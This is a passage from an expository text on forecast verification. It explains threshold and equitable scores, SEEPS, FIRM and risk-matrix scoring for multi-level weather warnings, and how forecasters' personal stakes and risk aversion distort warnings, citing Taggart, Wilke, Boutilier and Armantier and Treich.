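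Gandin and Murphy made this property a general requirement in 1992, calling a score *equitable* if it gives every constant forecast and every random forecast the same expected value. Rodwell and colleagues give a good reason for requiring this. If two worthless forecasting systems can receive different scores, the lower-scoring one might gain a little skill and still rank below the other. This happened to Finley's forecasts when they were scored by the number of correct answers. Equitable scores also run from 0 for no skill to 1 for perfection in every climate, which makes it easier to compare or combine results from different climates.

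### The base rate as a threshold

The price of equitability is that the agency no longer chooses the threshold. In the river forecaster's record, each hit adds 1/65 to the Peirce score, because there were 65 floods, and each false alarm subtracts 1/935. Warning is worthwhile when

p/65 > (1 − p)/935,

or when p exceeds 65/1,000. The effective threshold is the base rate, here 6.5%. She can raise her score from 0.67 to 0.72 by also warning on the days when the chance was 10%, which adds 10 hits and 90 false alarms.

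The same holds for Gerrity's 1992 score, which extends Peirce's to more than two categories and is identical to it when there are only two. Taggart and colleagues observe that if an event occurs less than 1% of the time, a forecaster can improve an equitable score by warning whenever the chance is above 1%, even if the many false alarms destroy public trust. A directive might deliberately set a threshold that low because of the harm an event could do, as the asteroid network's does for impacts. Under the Peirce score, the threshold would be low for any rare event, however harmless.

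The threshold also moves. The relevant base rate is that of the days on which the agency will judge the forecaster, and she does not know it until they are over. For a forecaster with no other knowledge of the climate, Mason showed that the best rule after n cases is to warn when

p > (h + m + 1) / (n + 2).

If there has been one flood in the first 38 days, the forecaster should warn when the probability of a flood is above 2/40, or 5%. If there is still only one after 98 days, the threshold falls to 2/100, or 2%. An agency can stop this drift by using the base rate of a fixed past period. That would make the threshold predictable, but it still would not depend on the costs of false alarms and missed floods.

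Equitability and a freely chosen threshold are incompatible. If r is the base rate, the expected threshold score is t(1 − r) per day for someone who always warns and (1 − t)r for someone who never does. These are equal only when t = r. Taggart and Loveday prove a general version of this result. Under a 20% rule, the totals for the river forecaster's record are 187 for always warning and 52 for never warning, so always warning is much worse.

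That seems fair, because a shopkeeper who should act at 20% would lose more by moving his stock every day than by never moving it. Taggart and Loveday argue that constant forecasts need not all receive the same score, because some are better calibrated than others, and that the best of them may be a more sensible zero point. On that scale, the forecaster who follows the directive has cut the penalty by about half, from 52 to 25. An agency that reports such a percentage should fix the divisor beforehand, since one that depends on the year's floods could change the incentives again.

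### SEEPS and one forecast in nine climates

SEEPS (Stable Equitable Error in Probability Space) is probably the most prominent equitable score today. Rodwell and colleagues designed it at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) to judge daily rain forecasts. According to *WeatherBench 2* (2023), which sets out standard tests for AI weather models, ECMWF and the World Meteorological Organization both use it to routinely evaluate single-value rain forecasts.

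SEEPS sorts each day into "dry" (at most 0.2 mm), "light" or "heavy". It sets the boundary between light and heavy at each location so that light rain is twice as common there as heavy rain. The score adds a separate penalty for each boundary that lies between the forecast category and the observed one. Each part works like a threshold score whose threshold is the local base rate, meaning how often rain exceeds that boundary.

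Taggart and Loveday give the example of a forecaster who thinks there is a 40% chance of a dry day, 50% of light rain and 10% of heavy rain. Her best category depends on where she is:

| Dry days in the local climate | Chance of any rain: forecast / usual | Chance of heavy rain: forecast / usual | Best category under SEEPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% / 70% | 10% / 23% | Dry |
| 50% | 60% / 50% | 10% / 17% | Light |
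| 80% | 60% / 20% | 10% / 7% | Heavy |

In the driest of the three places she should forecast heavy rain while believing that there is a 90% chance of something else.

Their main experiment concerns a band of showers crossing nine places where it normally rains on 10% to 90% of days, depending on the place. Every place has the same forecast, with a 65% chance of some rain, a 23% chance of more than 5 mm and a 2.5% chance of more than 10 mm. The forecast mean is 2.9 mm and the median is 2.5 mm. The forecaster must reduce this forecast to a single amount of rain in millimetres.

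Under two equitable scores designed for single numbers, the best report falls from 11.6 mm in the driest place to 0 mm in the wettest. The chance of more than 11.6 mm is only about 1%, but that is no lower than usual for the driest place. In the wettest place, rain is more likely than not but still less likely than usual. SEEPS produces a coarser version of the same pattern, in which the best report is the heavy category (above roughly 6 mm) in places where it rains on 40% of days or fewer, and the dry category in places where it rains on 70% or more.

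A reader would need to know the local climate to make sense of these numbers. If the forecaster reported the mean or the median instead, she would report the same number in all nine places.

Developers use scores to choose between versions of a computer model, so a score can influence the forecasts even though the model does not adjust them to score well. Taggart and Loveday conclude that SEEPS in effect rewards a model that handles weather systems well but produces too much rain in dry climates and too little in wet ones.

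Defenders of equitable scores also claim that these scores make the overall mix of forecasts resemble the mix of outcomes. Gandin and Murphy worried that other scores would lead forecasters to predict near-normal conditions more often than they occur. Taggart and Loveday tested this on simulated data with perfectly calibrated forecasts. Their results support the worry, but also show that equitable scores do not reliably fix the problem. With three equally common categories, forecasters who reported the category containing the mean used the middle one too often, especially when uncertainty was high, while those who optimized an equitable score used it too rarely. When the forecasts were single numbers, the mean forecasts varied too little and the equitable forecasts too much, and the mean forecasts came closer to the observations.

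### Does SEEPS resist hedging?

"Hedging" has two meanings, which explains an apparent contradiction about SEEPS. Rodwell and colleagues state that SEEPS discourages hedging, and *WeatherBench 2* repeats that it was designed to do so, yet in the rain experiment a forecaster gains by reporting 11.6 mm in one place and nothing in another.

In Murphy's sense, a forecaster hedges before she issues the forecast. Rodwell and colleagues follow a different usage, which Taggart and Loveday trace to Stephenson's *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill* (2000). In this usage, hedging means improving the score of a finished set of forecasts by systematically relabelling some of them, such as changing a random tenth of the non-warnings to warnings. That change always raises the hit rate if there were any misses, and changing warnings to non-warnings would have raised Finley's share of correct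 forecasts.

It is hard to improve a SEEPS score by relabelling forecasts. Rodwell and colleagues show that moving some forecasts from one category to the next can improve the average score only if the original category occurred less often when it was forecast than it does in general. This will seldom be true of forecasts that contain any real information.

The Peirce score shows how little this implies about a forecaster's choices beforehand. Suppose the river forecaster has followed the directive and scored 0.67. If someone turns a random half of her warnings into silences, the score falls to 0.33. If someone turns a random tenth of her 900 silences into warnings, it falls to 0.60. But she can use her beliefs to choose which silences to change, and if she adds warnings on the 100 days when her probability was 10%, the score rises to 0.72.

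Taggart and Loveday add that it makes little sense to call SEEPS resistant to hedging in Murphy's sense, since it does not score probabilities. For a forecaster without a directive, the score serves as one. They recommend dropping the word "hedging" and stating what forecast each score encourages. But the word still has a clear use for warnings under a directive. A forecaster who warns at 10% to raise her Peirce score, when the directive is to stay silent at that probability, is hedging.

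## How can several warning levels be scored together?

Many warning services use several levels, such as yellow, orange and red. An agency can score the levels together by treating each boundary between levels as a separate yes-or-no warning. It then applies the threshold score at each boundary and adds the results.

### The FIRM score

Taggart and colleagues score several levels together with the FIRM score, short for Fixed Risk Multicategorical. The agency chooses the boundaries between levels, for example 50 mm and 100 mm of rain in a day. It then sets one mandated threshold t for all of them and gives each boundary a weight v that reflects how important it is to be on the right side of it. The forecaster's penalty at each boundary is v times the threshold score. This is v × t if her warning is above a boundary that the rain does not pass, and v × (1 − t) if it is below one that the rain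 does pass. The matching directive is to issue the highest level for which the chance of reaching at least that level is above t.

With a threshold of 25%, a weight of 1 for the lower boundary and a weight of 4 for the upper one, the penalties are:

| Warning issued | Up to 50 mm falls | 50–100 mm falls | Over 100 mm falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.75 | 3.75 |
| Heavy rain | 0.25 | 0 | 3 |
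| Very heavy rain | 1.25 | 1 | 0 |

The 3.75 in the top row is the sum of the penalties for two misses, 1 × 0.75 at the lower boundary and 4 × 0.75 at the upper one.

Suppose one forecaster warns of very heavy rain and another issues no warning. If 120 mm falls, the first gets no penalty and the second gets a penalty of 3.75. If 70 mm falls, both are wrong by one level, but the first gets a penalty of 1 and the second gets 0.75. A miss is penalized three times as much as a false alarm at the same boundary, but the first forecaster's false alarm gets the larger penalty because it was at the upper boundary, which has four times the weight of the lower one.

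### What the weights change

Raising a warning by one level affects only the boundary it crosses. If p is the chance that the rain will pass that boundary, the step changes the expected penalty by

v(t − p),

which is the result for a single warning multiplied by v. A positive weight can make this number larger or smaller but cannot change its sign, so it cannot turn a worthwhile step into a bad one.

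For example, suppose a forecaster believes there is a 60% chance of more than 50 mm of rain and a 30% chance of more than 100 mm. Her expected penalty is 1.35 if she issues no warning. A heavy rain warning lowers it by 0.35, to 1.00, and a very heavy rain warning lowers it by another 4 × 0.05, to 0.80. She should therefore issue the highest warning, as the directive requires. If the agency swapped the weights, the three expected penalties would be 2.025, 0.625 and 0.575, and the highest warning would still be best.

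The weights do affect how forecasters compare. On the day with 70 mm of rain, equal weights would have reversed the result, with a penalty of 0.25 for the very heavy rain warning and 0.75 for no warning. An agency that picked the weights after seeing the record could therefore favour whichever forecaster it liked. Taggart and Wilke insist that the agency choose the weights beforehand and, ideally, tell the forecasters what they are.

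Equal weights are simple, but because few days have extreme rain, a forecasting system that is poor at recognizing it can still have a good average score. If an agency cannot estimate the harm done by mistakes at each boundary, Taggart and colleagues suggest a weight of 1/r, where r is how often rain passed that boundary over a fixed past period. The base rate would then determine only how much each boundary counts, whereas under the Peirce score it determines when to warn.

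### Smaller penalties for near misses

Under the penalties in the table, a forecaster who warns of heavy rain receives a penalty of 3 whether 101 mm falls or 300 mm, which many people would find harsh. A variation of the FIRM score makes the penalty grow with the distance between the measured rainfall and the boundary, up to a maximum distance a. If the boundary is 100 mm and a is 20 mm, her penalty is a quarter of the full amount when 105 mm falls and the full amount at 120 mm or more. The same reduction applies to false alarms.

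The discount also changes when she should warn. For example, suppose the 100 mm boundary is the only one, with a threshold of 25% and a weight of 1. If she gives 105 mm a 30% chance and 60 mm a 70% chance, her expected penalty is 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.175 for warning and 0.75 × 0.3 × ¼ = 0.056 for not warning. She should not warn, even though the chance of passing the boundary is above 25%. If she gives 150 mm a 20% chance and 95 mm an 80% chance, her expected penalty is 0.05 for warning and 0.15 for not warning, so she should warn even though the chance of passing the boundary is below 25%.

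The directive that matches the discounted score is to warn when the *Huber quantile* is above the boundary. This is the amount of rain at which the expected penalties for warning and not warning would be equal if the boundary were set there. As a shrinks to zero, the directive becomes the ordinary 25% rule. If a has no limit and t is 50%, the Huber quantile is the mean, so the forecaster should issue the level that contains her expected rainfall.

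Taggart and colleagues argue that discounting often models the economic cost of errors better, since an extra millimetre of rain rarely turns a harmless day into a disaster. They acknowledge that few people know what a Huber quantile is, and that the agency would have to keep the measured amounts as well as the counts of hits and misses. An agency that has told its forecasters to warn above a fixed probability should not use the discount, because it would again reward them for disobeying that instruction.

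### Faults in ordinary risk matrices

Other services choose the warning level from a risk matrix, with severity across the columns and likelihood up the rows. Taggart and Wilke identify several faults in how the Met Office presents its matrix.

The bottom row of the matrix, for the lowest likelihood, contains some yellow cells. An earlier description of the scheme defined this likelihood as anything below 20%, with no minimum. There is always some chance of severe weather, so a forecaster who took the matrix literally would have a yellow warning in force every day. In practice, the Met Office requires some small likelihood before it warns. Taggart and Wilke avoid the problem by requiring that the bottom row never produce a warning.

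The severity columns cause a less obvious fault if they divide the possible outcomes into separate groups. Suppose a yellow warning requires a probability of at least 10% in one of the columns, and compare two forecasts:

| | Moderate | Severe | Extreme | Any of the three | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast A | 9% | 9% | 9% | 27% | None |
| Forecast B | 11% | 0% | 0% | 11% | Yellow |

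Forecast A is clearly more threatening, but no single column reaches 10%, so it produces no warning.

Taggart and Wilke fix this by nesting the levels, so that the columns mean "moderate or worse", "severe or worse" and "extreme". Forecast A then has probabilities of 27%, 18% and 9%, and forecast B has 11%, 0% and 0%. Both still produce a yellow warning under the matrix that Taggart and Wilke use for this example, because it has too few colours to distinguish every degree of danger. But if the colours never become less serious from left to right or from bottom to top, a rise in any of the nested probabilities cannot lower the warning, so A's warning can no longer be lower than B's.

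The Met Office's forecasters also mark only one cell. A storm might have a 60% chance of at least moderate effects and a 15% chance of extreme ones, and forecasters cannot record both with a single mark. Taggart and Wilke ask forecasters to mark a likelihood in every severity column and issue the highest warning level among the marked cells.

### The risk matrix score

Their invented river town, with its thresholds of 50% at 3 metres, 25% at 4 metres and 20% at 6 metres, shows how to score such a matrix. The three heights correspond to yellow, orange and red warnings. (One sentence in Taggart and Wilke gives 25% for red, but both the derivation and the matrix use 20%.)

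The town also has to decide how much each level matters. A mistake about yellow means unnecessary detour signs or late ones, while a mistake about red means a needless evacuation or stranded residents. The town settles on weights of 1, 3 and 10. If every level below the one issued is also justified, the penalties are:

| Warning | River peaks up to 3 m | 3–4 m | 4–6 m | Above 6 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
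| None | 0 | 0.5 | 2.75 | 10.75 |
| Yellow | 0.5 | 0 | 2.25 | 10.25 |
| Orange | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 8 |
| Red | 3.25 | 2.75 | 2 | 0 |

Despite the large numbers on the right, a forecaster who issues a red warning on a doubtful day raises her expected penalty. Suppose she puts the chance of passing the three heights at 60%, 30% and 15%. Under the directive, she should issue an orange warning, which has an expected penalty of 1.925. A red warning would remove the risk of a penalty of 8 for a missed disaster, but it would add an 85% chance of a penalty of 2 for a false alarm at 6 metres, raising her expected penalty to 2.425.

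Different thresholds for different levels can cause problems if the forecaster reports only a level. Suppose she puts the chance of passing 3 metres at 40%, 4 metres at 30% and 6 metres at zero, so that orange is justified but yellow is not. If an orange warning also counts as a forecast that the river will pass 3 metres, her expected penalty is 0.875 for no warning, 0.975 for yellow and 0.825 for orange, which makes yellow, the middle option, the worst of the three. Taggart and colleagues describe a case with thresholds of 90% and 10% in which no warning and the highest warning tie for best. They advise public services to use one threshold for all levels or to issue separate warnings.

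The risk matrix avoids this conflict because the forecaster reports a likelihood for each height. She can report a likelihood below 50% for 3 metres and above 25% for 4 metres, which lowers her expected penalty to 0.725. The highest cell she chooses gives an orange warning. The townspeople may still find it odd that, when the chance of passing 3 metres is 40%, a rise from 24% to 26% in the chance of passing 4 metres would take them from no warning straight to orange.

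The score so far counts only the three decisions that determine the colour, and Taggart and Wilke call it the *warning score*. The full *risk matrix score* can also count whether the forecaster chose the right row in each column. With three severity columns and three probability thresholds, there are nine decisions, each with its own threshold score and weight. The total is consistent as long as no weight is negative.

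In an example for Sydney, the likelihood thresholds are 10%, 40% and 70%, and the columns are for more than 100, 150 and 200 mm of rain. All nine weights are 1. The forecaster chooses "likely" (40–70%) for the first column and "possible" (10–40%) for the other two, and 136 mm falls. Her penalty in the first column is 0.3, because she stayed below the 70% threshold and more than 100 mm fell. Her penalty in each of the other columns is 0.1, because she went above the 10% threshold and the rain didn't reach 150 mm. Her total penalty is 0.5. A forecaster who chose "unlikely" in every column would have a penalty of 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.8, all of it from the first column.

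Taggart and Wilke argue, without a formal proof, that essentially every consistent score for a risk matrix has this form. The familiar method of ranking risks by multiplying likelihood by severity does not have this form.

### Six invented forecasters

To test whether the scores rank forecasters sensibly, Taggart and Wilke simulated a heat warning service with severity levels at 35, 37 and 40 °C and likelihood thresholds of 10%, 30% and 50%. Each day's maximum temperature was the sum of three random parts. The seasonal part had a mean of 20 °C and a standard deviation of 10 °C. The parts for passing weather systems and small local effects had standard deviations of 5 °C and 2 °C. Temperatures exceeded the three severity levels on about 9%, 7% and 4% of days.

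None of the six forecasters knew the local effects, but all drew correct probabilities from what they knew. Three followed the directive. The first of these knew only the general climate, which never justified a warning. The second also knew the seasonal part, and the third, the best informed, knew both of these and the weather systems. The other three forecasters had the same information as the best informed but departed from the directive. One over-warned, using thresholds of 5%, 20% and 40%, and another under-warned, using 20%, 40% and 60%. The last always issued the right colour but carelessly marked the wrong cell whenever another cell in the same column had that colour.

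The average scores over a million simulated days, with all weights equal to 1, were:

| Forecaster | Risk matrix score | Warning score |
|---|---|---|
| Well informed | 0.0658 | 0.0333 |
| Over-warning | 0.0689 | 0.0350 |
| Under-warning | 0.0693 | 0.0352 |
| Seasonal | 0.1882 | 0.0984 |
| Careless | 0.2175 | 0.0333 |
| Never warns | 0.4178 | 0.2267 |

The well-informed forecaster scored best on both measures, though she tied with the careless one on the warning score. Her other leads were statistically significant. Taggart and Wilke fixed each forecaster's behaviour beforehand, so the simulation shows that the scores rank forecasters correctly, but it does not test whether people would change their behaviour to improve their scores.

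The over-warning and under-warning forecasters disobeyed the directive but scored only about 5% worse than the well-informed one, while the seasonal forecaster obeyed it and had penalties almost three times as high. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster follows the directive, since she may simply have excellent information. An agency can still use the score to give forecasters an incentive to obey.

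The careless forecaster's warnings were as good as anyone's, but his matrices were so inaccurate that he ranked behind the seasonal forecaster on the full risk matrix score. If the public sees only the colour, the warning score is enough. A service that publishes its matrices, as the Met Office does, should also score the cells that do not affect the colour.

### Thresholds that change with lead time

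A service may want stronger evidence for a warning three days ahead than for one on the same morning. Taggart and Wilke allow for this by using a separate matrix for each period before the event. In their illustration, forecasters can issue only yellow warnings two days ahead, but can also issue orange and red ones from the day before. The warning level in a given cell never falls from one matrix to the next as the event approaches.

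The agency can score each period with the thresholds and weights of that period's matrix, but the totals are not directly comparable. If each distinction between colours has a weight of 1, the weights in the three matrices add up to 1, 3 and 6. The average penalty can therefore rise as the event approaches, even if the forecasts improve.

Taggart and colleagues show one way to choose an early threshold. They assumed that retracting an early warning was 15 times as bad as failing to warn early and then warning at the standard time. Using two years of rainfall forecasts for New South Wales, they set the threshold for warning of more than 50 mm of rain at 25% one day ahead, then looked for the best threshold two days ahead. It was about 35% for the Bureau of Meteorology's automated forecasts and 40% for its official ones. The calculation uses only the sequence of warnings, not whether the rain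 came, so it leaves out what people lose by having less time to prepare. A town that needs two days to evacuate a hospital might want a lower early threshold.

The agency should use the retraction penalty only to choose the threshold. If it also penalized the forecaster for each retraction, she could avoid the penalty by leaving a warning in place after the danger had passed.

Taggart and Wilke also suggest that a service might cancel warnings at a lower probability than it issues them, to avoid issuing, cancelling and reissuing a warning as the probability fluctuates. But the forecaster's decision today then affects tomorrow's threshold, which can reward her for warning too early. Suppose she must issue a warning above 20% but cancel it only below 15%, and the agency scores her by whichever threshold applies. She puts the probability at 19.5% today and expects to put it at 17% tomorrow,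 when the danger will end. Warning today adds 0.005 to her expected penalty. But tomorrow she can then keep the warning at an expected penalty of 0.1245, whereas without one her best choice would be to stay silent, at 0.136. Warning today therefore lowers her total expected penalty by 0.0065.

Separate matrices can also give the forecaster some control over her own thresholds. Taggart and Wilke note in their *Authors' response* (2025) to the referees that new forecasts could shift an event's expected start into another period. A forecaster who wanted to avoid a red warning could then predict a later start. Fixing the periods by calendar day, as their illustration does, prevents this.

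### Impacts that are hard to define

Taylor (2023), in *The effect of likelihood and impact information on public response*, describes how weather services have moved from warning about measurements such as wind speed to warning about impacts. A Met Office red warning, for instance, means danger to life and substantial disruption are very likely. To score such a warning, someone has to decide afterwards whether the disruption was substantial, and reasonable people may disagree.

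Taggart and Wilke accept that vague categories are a problem. Such categories also make it unclear whether a forecaster has followed the directive, and changing the penalties doesn't help if nobody can tell which column of the matrix an outcome belongs in. Taggart and Wilke report that the Met Office reviews its warnings subjectively, and that a recent attempt at a more objective method ran into difficulties.

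They propose defining impacts by something measurable, such as the amount of damage in a specified area, but concede that suitable observations are still hard to obtain. The river town uses water levels instead. A gauge can show whether the river passed 4 metres, but that height closes the school only on a school day. If the river passed 4 metres on a Sunday, the score would penalize a forecaster who issued no warning because she correctly expected little disruption.

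The thresholds and weights also depend on what people say when the agency consults them. Samar Momin, who refereed Taggart and Wilke's paper, asked for a discussion of how subjective and variable such consultations can be, and the *Authors' response* left the question to further research. Disagreement about the weights is less serious than disagreement about the thresholds. If the town changed the weights from 1, 3 and 10 to 1, 2 and 5, a different forecaster might come first, but each forecaster's best warning would stay the same. If it raised the threshold for red from 20% to 25%, a forecaster who put the probability at 22% would no longer issue the red warning.

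## What if the forecaster has a stake in what the warning sets off?

A forecaster who dislikes the consequences of a warning acts as if the agency had raised the threshold. Suppose the agency deducts $10,000 from the river forecaster's bonus for each point of her threshold score. Under the 20% rule, a false alarm costs her $2,000 and a miss $8,000. Suppose also that the mayor has to pay for an evacuation after every warning, and that she would give up $500 to avoid displeasing him. On Thursday she puts the chance of a flood at 22%. A warning would cost her $1,560 in expected deductions plus the $500, or $2,060. Silence would cost her $1,760 in expected deductions, so she doesn't issue a warning.

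The $500 is her stake, b, and the $10,000 is her score weight, w. On average, a warning costs her wt(1 − p) + b and silence costs her w(1 − t)p. Warning is therefore better when

p > t + b/w.

Her effective threshold is 20% + 5% = 25%. The threshold score is still consistent, but it is no longer her only incentive. If her stake reached w(1 − t), or $8,000, she would stay silent even when she was certain of a flood. That would be a large stake for a river forecaster, but perhaps not for an AI developer whose own warning would delay a product.

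A smaller stake can still do harm. In the record of 1,000 days described earlier, the forecaster put the chance of a flood at 25% on 60 days. A stake of $1,000 per warning would raise her effective threshold to 30%, so she would drop the warnings on those days and 15 floods would go unannounced. Her total threshold score would worsen from 25 to 28, which would cost her $30,000, but she would avoid trouble with the mayor that is equivalent to a $60,000 loss.

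### When the published probability triggers the warning

An agency might ask the forecaster only for a probability, score it with the Brier score, and issue a warning automatically whenever the figure is above 20%. To prevent a warning, she can print exactly 20%. If she believes p, this costs her w(p − t)² on average and saves her b. With the same weight of $10,000 per point, she gains by it whenever

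p < t + √(b/w),

which is about 42%. On a day when she believes 40%, for example, printing 20% costs her an expected $400 and saves her $500. If the agency applied the threshold score to the same printed figure, she would lose $2,000.

The Brier score is weaker here because its penalty grows with the square of the distance between p and t, while the threshold score's penalty grows in proportion to the distance. To bring the effective threshold down to 25% with the Brier score alone, the agency would have to raise the weight to $200,000 per point, 20 times the weight required with the threshold score. The agency can avoid this by adding the two scores together, which gives an effective threshold of 24.8% if they count equally and 20.5% if the threshold score counts ten times as much.

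No proper or consistent score can remove the problem when the forecaster's probability is exactly the warning threshold t. Every such score is essentially a weighted sum of threshold scores, so with t at 20%, a forecaster who believes exactly 20% loses nothing in expected score by staying silent, and even the smallest stake determines whether they warn. A larger weight at t narrows the range of beliefs in which the forecaster gains by withholding a warning, but never eliminates it.

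### Four remedies

| Remedy | Example | Effective threshold | What the agency needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay b for each warning | $500 per warning | 20% | The size of the stake |
| Lower the scored threshold by b/w | Penalties of 0.15 and 0.85 | 20% | The size of the stake and of w |
| Raise w | $50,000 per point | 21% | Money, and an upper limit on the stake |
| Use a forecaster without a stake | The agency, not the mayor, renews her contract | 20% | Someone qualified and independent |

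Paying for warnings and lowering the scored threshold have the same effect on the forecaster's choice. The only difference is that the lower threshold leaves her $500 worse off after every flood, whether or not she warned. But when b/w is larger than t, lowering the threshold no longer works as a penalty, because the agency would have to reward false alarms. Under the asteroid network's 1% rule, a stake of just over 1% of w would be enough to cause this.

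Both methods also give the forecaster a reason to exaggerate her stake. If she convinces the agency that avoiding the mayor's displeasure is worth $700 to her, she makes $200 on every warning and her effective threshold falls to 18%. Raising w avoids this, since the agency doesn't need to know the stake exactly, but a single miss would cost her $40,000. Removing the stake seems best when possible, and it is the only option that doesn't require the agency to put a price on the mayor's displeasure.

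### Boutilier's compensation rule

Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, gives a general theory of how to pay an expert who has a stake in the decision based on her forecast. In his example, a mayor plans to hold a ceremony in the park but will rent a banquet hall if the chance of rain is above some threshold. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and may get a small kickback, so he has a reason to exaggerate the chance of rain. The mayor's choice doesn't affect the rain, an assumption that fails for warnings that prevent the harm they predict.

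The mayor can pay the forecaster the difference between what he would have gained from his preferred decision and what he gains from the actual one. If the kickback is worth $300, she pays him $300 when she uses the park and nothing when she rents the hall. He ends up with $300 either way, so he has no financial reason to lie or to tell the truth. This makes the rule proper but not strictly proper.

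Boutilier then proves that every proper compensation rule pays the expert a proper score minus whatever the expert gains from the decision. The rule is strictly proper if and only if the score is. The river forecaster loses $500 when a warning is issued, so the agency adds $500 to her payment. The amount can also depend on the outcome. If the mayor resents a needless evacuation more than a useful one, the agency can wait to see whether the river floods and pay the forecaster more after a false alarm.

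An expert who can refuse to forecast may need to be paid more. If the town never evacuates without a forecast, the river forecaster could avoid both the deductions and an evacuation by calling in sick on Thursday. Boutilier requires that an honest expert do at least as well by taking part as she would if the decision maker chose the option she liked best. The rule in the ceremony example is the cheapest proper rule that guarantees this. In the worst case, the payment must cover the whole gap between the expert's best and worst results, which might be more than the forecast is worth. Boutilier therefore recommends experts whose interests match the decision maker's, whose stakes are small by comparison, or whose employer can require them to forecast.

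Using several experts with a stake in the decision costs more than using one. In one common kind of prediction market, each expert revises the previous forecast and pays the previous expert's score, so the organizer pays only for the last forecast. But Boutilier finds that when the experts care about the decision, the organizer generally has to subsidize them, and the subsidy grows in proportion to their number.

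### When the stake is only roughly known

Suppose the agency knows only that the forecaster's stake is between $400 and $700, and pays her $550 per warning. Her remaining stake is at most $150 in either direction, so her effective threshold under the threshold score is between 18.5% and 21.5%. Under the Brier score with an automatic warning, it could be anywhere between about 8% and 32%.

Boutilier derives bounds of this kind for any number of possible decisions. If the decision maker knows each of the expert's gains to within δ, the expert can gain at most 2δ by misreporting. For scores that curve as the Brier score does, the largest worthwhile distortion grows with the square root of δ, so halving the distortion requires knowing the stake four times as precisely. He also points out that a distortion matters only if it changes the decision. The score should therefore be steepest near the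 probabilities at which the decision changes, and steeper where a wrong decision does more harm. The threshold score is the extreme case of this design. The remaining distortion does little harm because it occurs where the decision is close.

The agency could try to keep the threshold for an automatic warning secret. Boutilier shows that this weakens the incentive to misreport but does not remove it, because the forecaster can still guess the threshold. He also suggests making the decision partly random, so that no single forecast value triggers the warning, but leaves a full analysis for later work. For example, the chance of a warning could rise evenly from zero when the forecaster prints 0% to certainty when she prints 40%. Each percentage point she takes off her forecast then saves her $12.50 on average. Under the Brier score with a weight of $10,000, she does best to print about 6 points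 less than she believes over most of that range. This would replace a large distortion near the threshold with a smaller one nearly everywhere, and the town would receive some warnings on days when the directive calls for none.

### Blame for misses and attention for warnings

Some stakes make a forecaster warn too often. If she enjoys the attention that each warning brings, b is negative. Attention worth $600 would lower her effective threshold to 14%, so she would warn on Monday, when she puts the probability at 15%. At $2,000 or more, she would warn every day. A smaller stake has the same effect when the threshold is low. Under a 1% rule with the same weight, attention worth just over $100 would make her warn every day.

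Blame for unannounced floods works differently, because she suffers it only if a flood comes. If c is the cost to her of that blame, apart from the score, her effective threshold is

(t + b/w) / (1 + c/w).

With no other stake and blame worth $6,000, her threshold for warning would be 12.5%. Blame can bring the threshold close to zero, but it never makes her warn when she is sure the river won't flood.

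The two kinds of pressure can cancel out. If each warning costs her $500 with the mayor and each unannounced flood costs her $2,500 with the townspeople, the formula puts her effective threshold at 0.25/1.25, which is the mandated 20%. Paying her $500 per warning would then lower it to 16%. In general, the pressures cancel when c = b/t. An agency shouldn't count on this, but it should consider both pressures before it compensates her for one of them.

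### Forecasters who dislike risk

The calculations so far assume that the forecaster cares only about her average gain or loss. Most people also dislike large uncertain losses. Economists describe this with a utility function that rises more slowly as a person gets richer, such as the square root of wealth. If the river forecaster has $50,000 and this utility function, her effective thresholds under the 20% rule are:

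| Stake in a warning | w = $10,000 | w = $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5% | 16.0% |
| $500 | 24.4% | 16.9% |

The forecaster's penalty for a miss is four times her penalty for a false alarm, but it matters more than four times as much to her, so she warns at a lower probability than she should. Raising w to overcome her stake makes this worse, and in the example she goes from warning too rarely to warning too often.

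Published probabilities are affected too. Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, prove that a risk-averse person reports a probability closer to 50% than her true belief, under any proper score that pays the same for a report of 50% whatever happens. She does this under the Brier score, for example, because a report closer to 50% makes her payment more certain. Suppose the forecaster receives $10,000 minus $10,000 times her Brier score, and her utility is the square root of that payment. On Monday, when she believes 15%, her best report is then almost 22%, which would trigger an automatic warning.

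Changing the size of the payments may not help. Armantier and Treich show that larger payments increase this bias in people who become less willing to risk a given share of their income as it grows, and reduce it in people who become more willing.

A lottery can remove the effect in theory. The agency offers a fixed prize and subtracts the forecaster's threshold score from her chance of winning it. A false alarm lowers the chance from 100% to 80%, and a miss lowers it to 20%. On Thursday she has an 84.4% chance of the prize if she warns and 82.4% if she doesn't. Since she either wins the prize or doesn't, her attitude to risk no longer affects which choice is better. But Armantier and Treich report doubts about whether this controls for risk attitudes in practice, and they point out that it works only if everything at stake takes the form of lottery tickets. The mayor's displeasure would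 not be part of the lottery, so it could still affect her choice.

### An experiment with dice

Armantier and Treich also studied stakes in the event itself. A forecaster who owns a house by the river loses money in a flood whether or not she warns. If she is risk-neutral, this does not change her best report, because the loss depends only on the outcome. If she is risk-averse, she can use the score as insurance by reporting a higher probability, which pays her more when the river floods. A risk-averse forecaster who would profit from the event should report a lower probability for the same reason.

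An experiment in June 2009 tested this on 301 current and former university students in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso. Each participant considered 30 events determined by two ten-sided dice, with probabilities from 3% to 90%. For each event, the participant chose one of 149 pairs of payments, with one payment if the event occurred and the other if it didn't. The payments were based on the Brier score, so each choice corresponded to a reported probability, though the instructions did not describe it that way. The experimenters then drew one event at random, rolled the dice and paid everyone in the room according to their choice for that event.

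In the control group, the score paid up to 4,000 CFA francs, or about $9. Other groups received ten times as much, a flat fee, a bonus if the event occurred, or 2,000 francs that they could bet on the event. The highest possible payment, 40,000 francs, was slightly more than a graduate's average starting salary for a month. Armantier and Treich fitted a curve to each group's reports. For the simplest events, those curves imply the following reports:

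| Group | Report for a 15% event | Report for a 90% event |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% | 84% |
| Ten times the payment | 40% | 67% |
| Flat fee | 18% | 88% |
| Bonus of 2,000 francs | 25% | 79% |
| Bonus of 8,000 francs | 26% | 74% |
| Bet that returns double | 30% | 78% |
| Bet that returns four times as much | 27% | 73% |

Even the control group would have triggered a warning for a 15% event under the 20% rule. The larger payments made the reports much worse, which is a serious objection to relying on a high w. Participants who received a flat fee gave reports that were more accurate on average but noisier, with about twice as many extreme values as the control group's.

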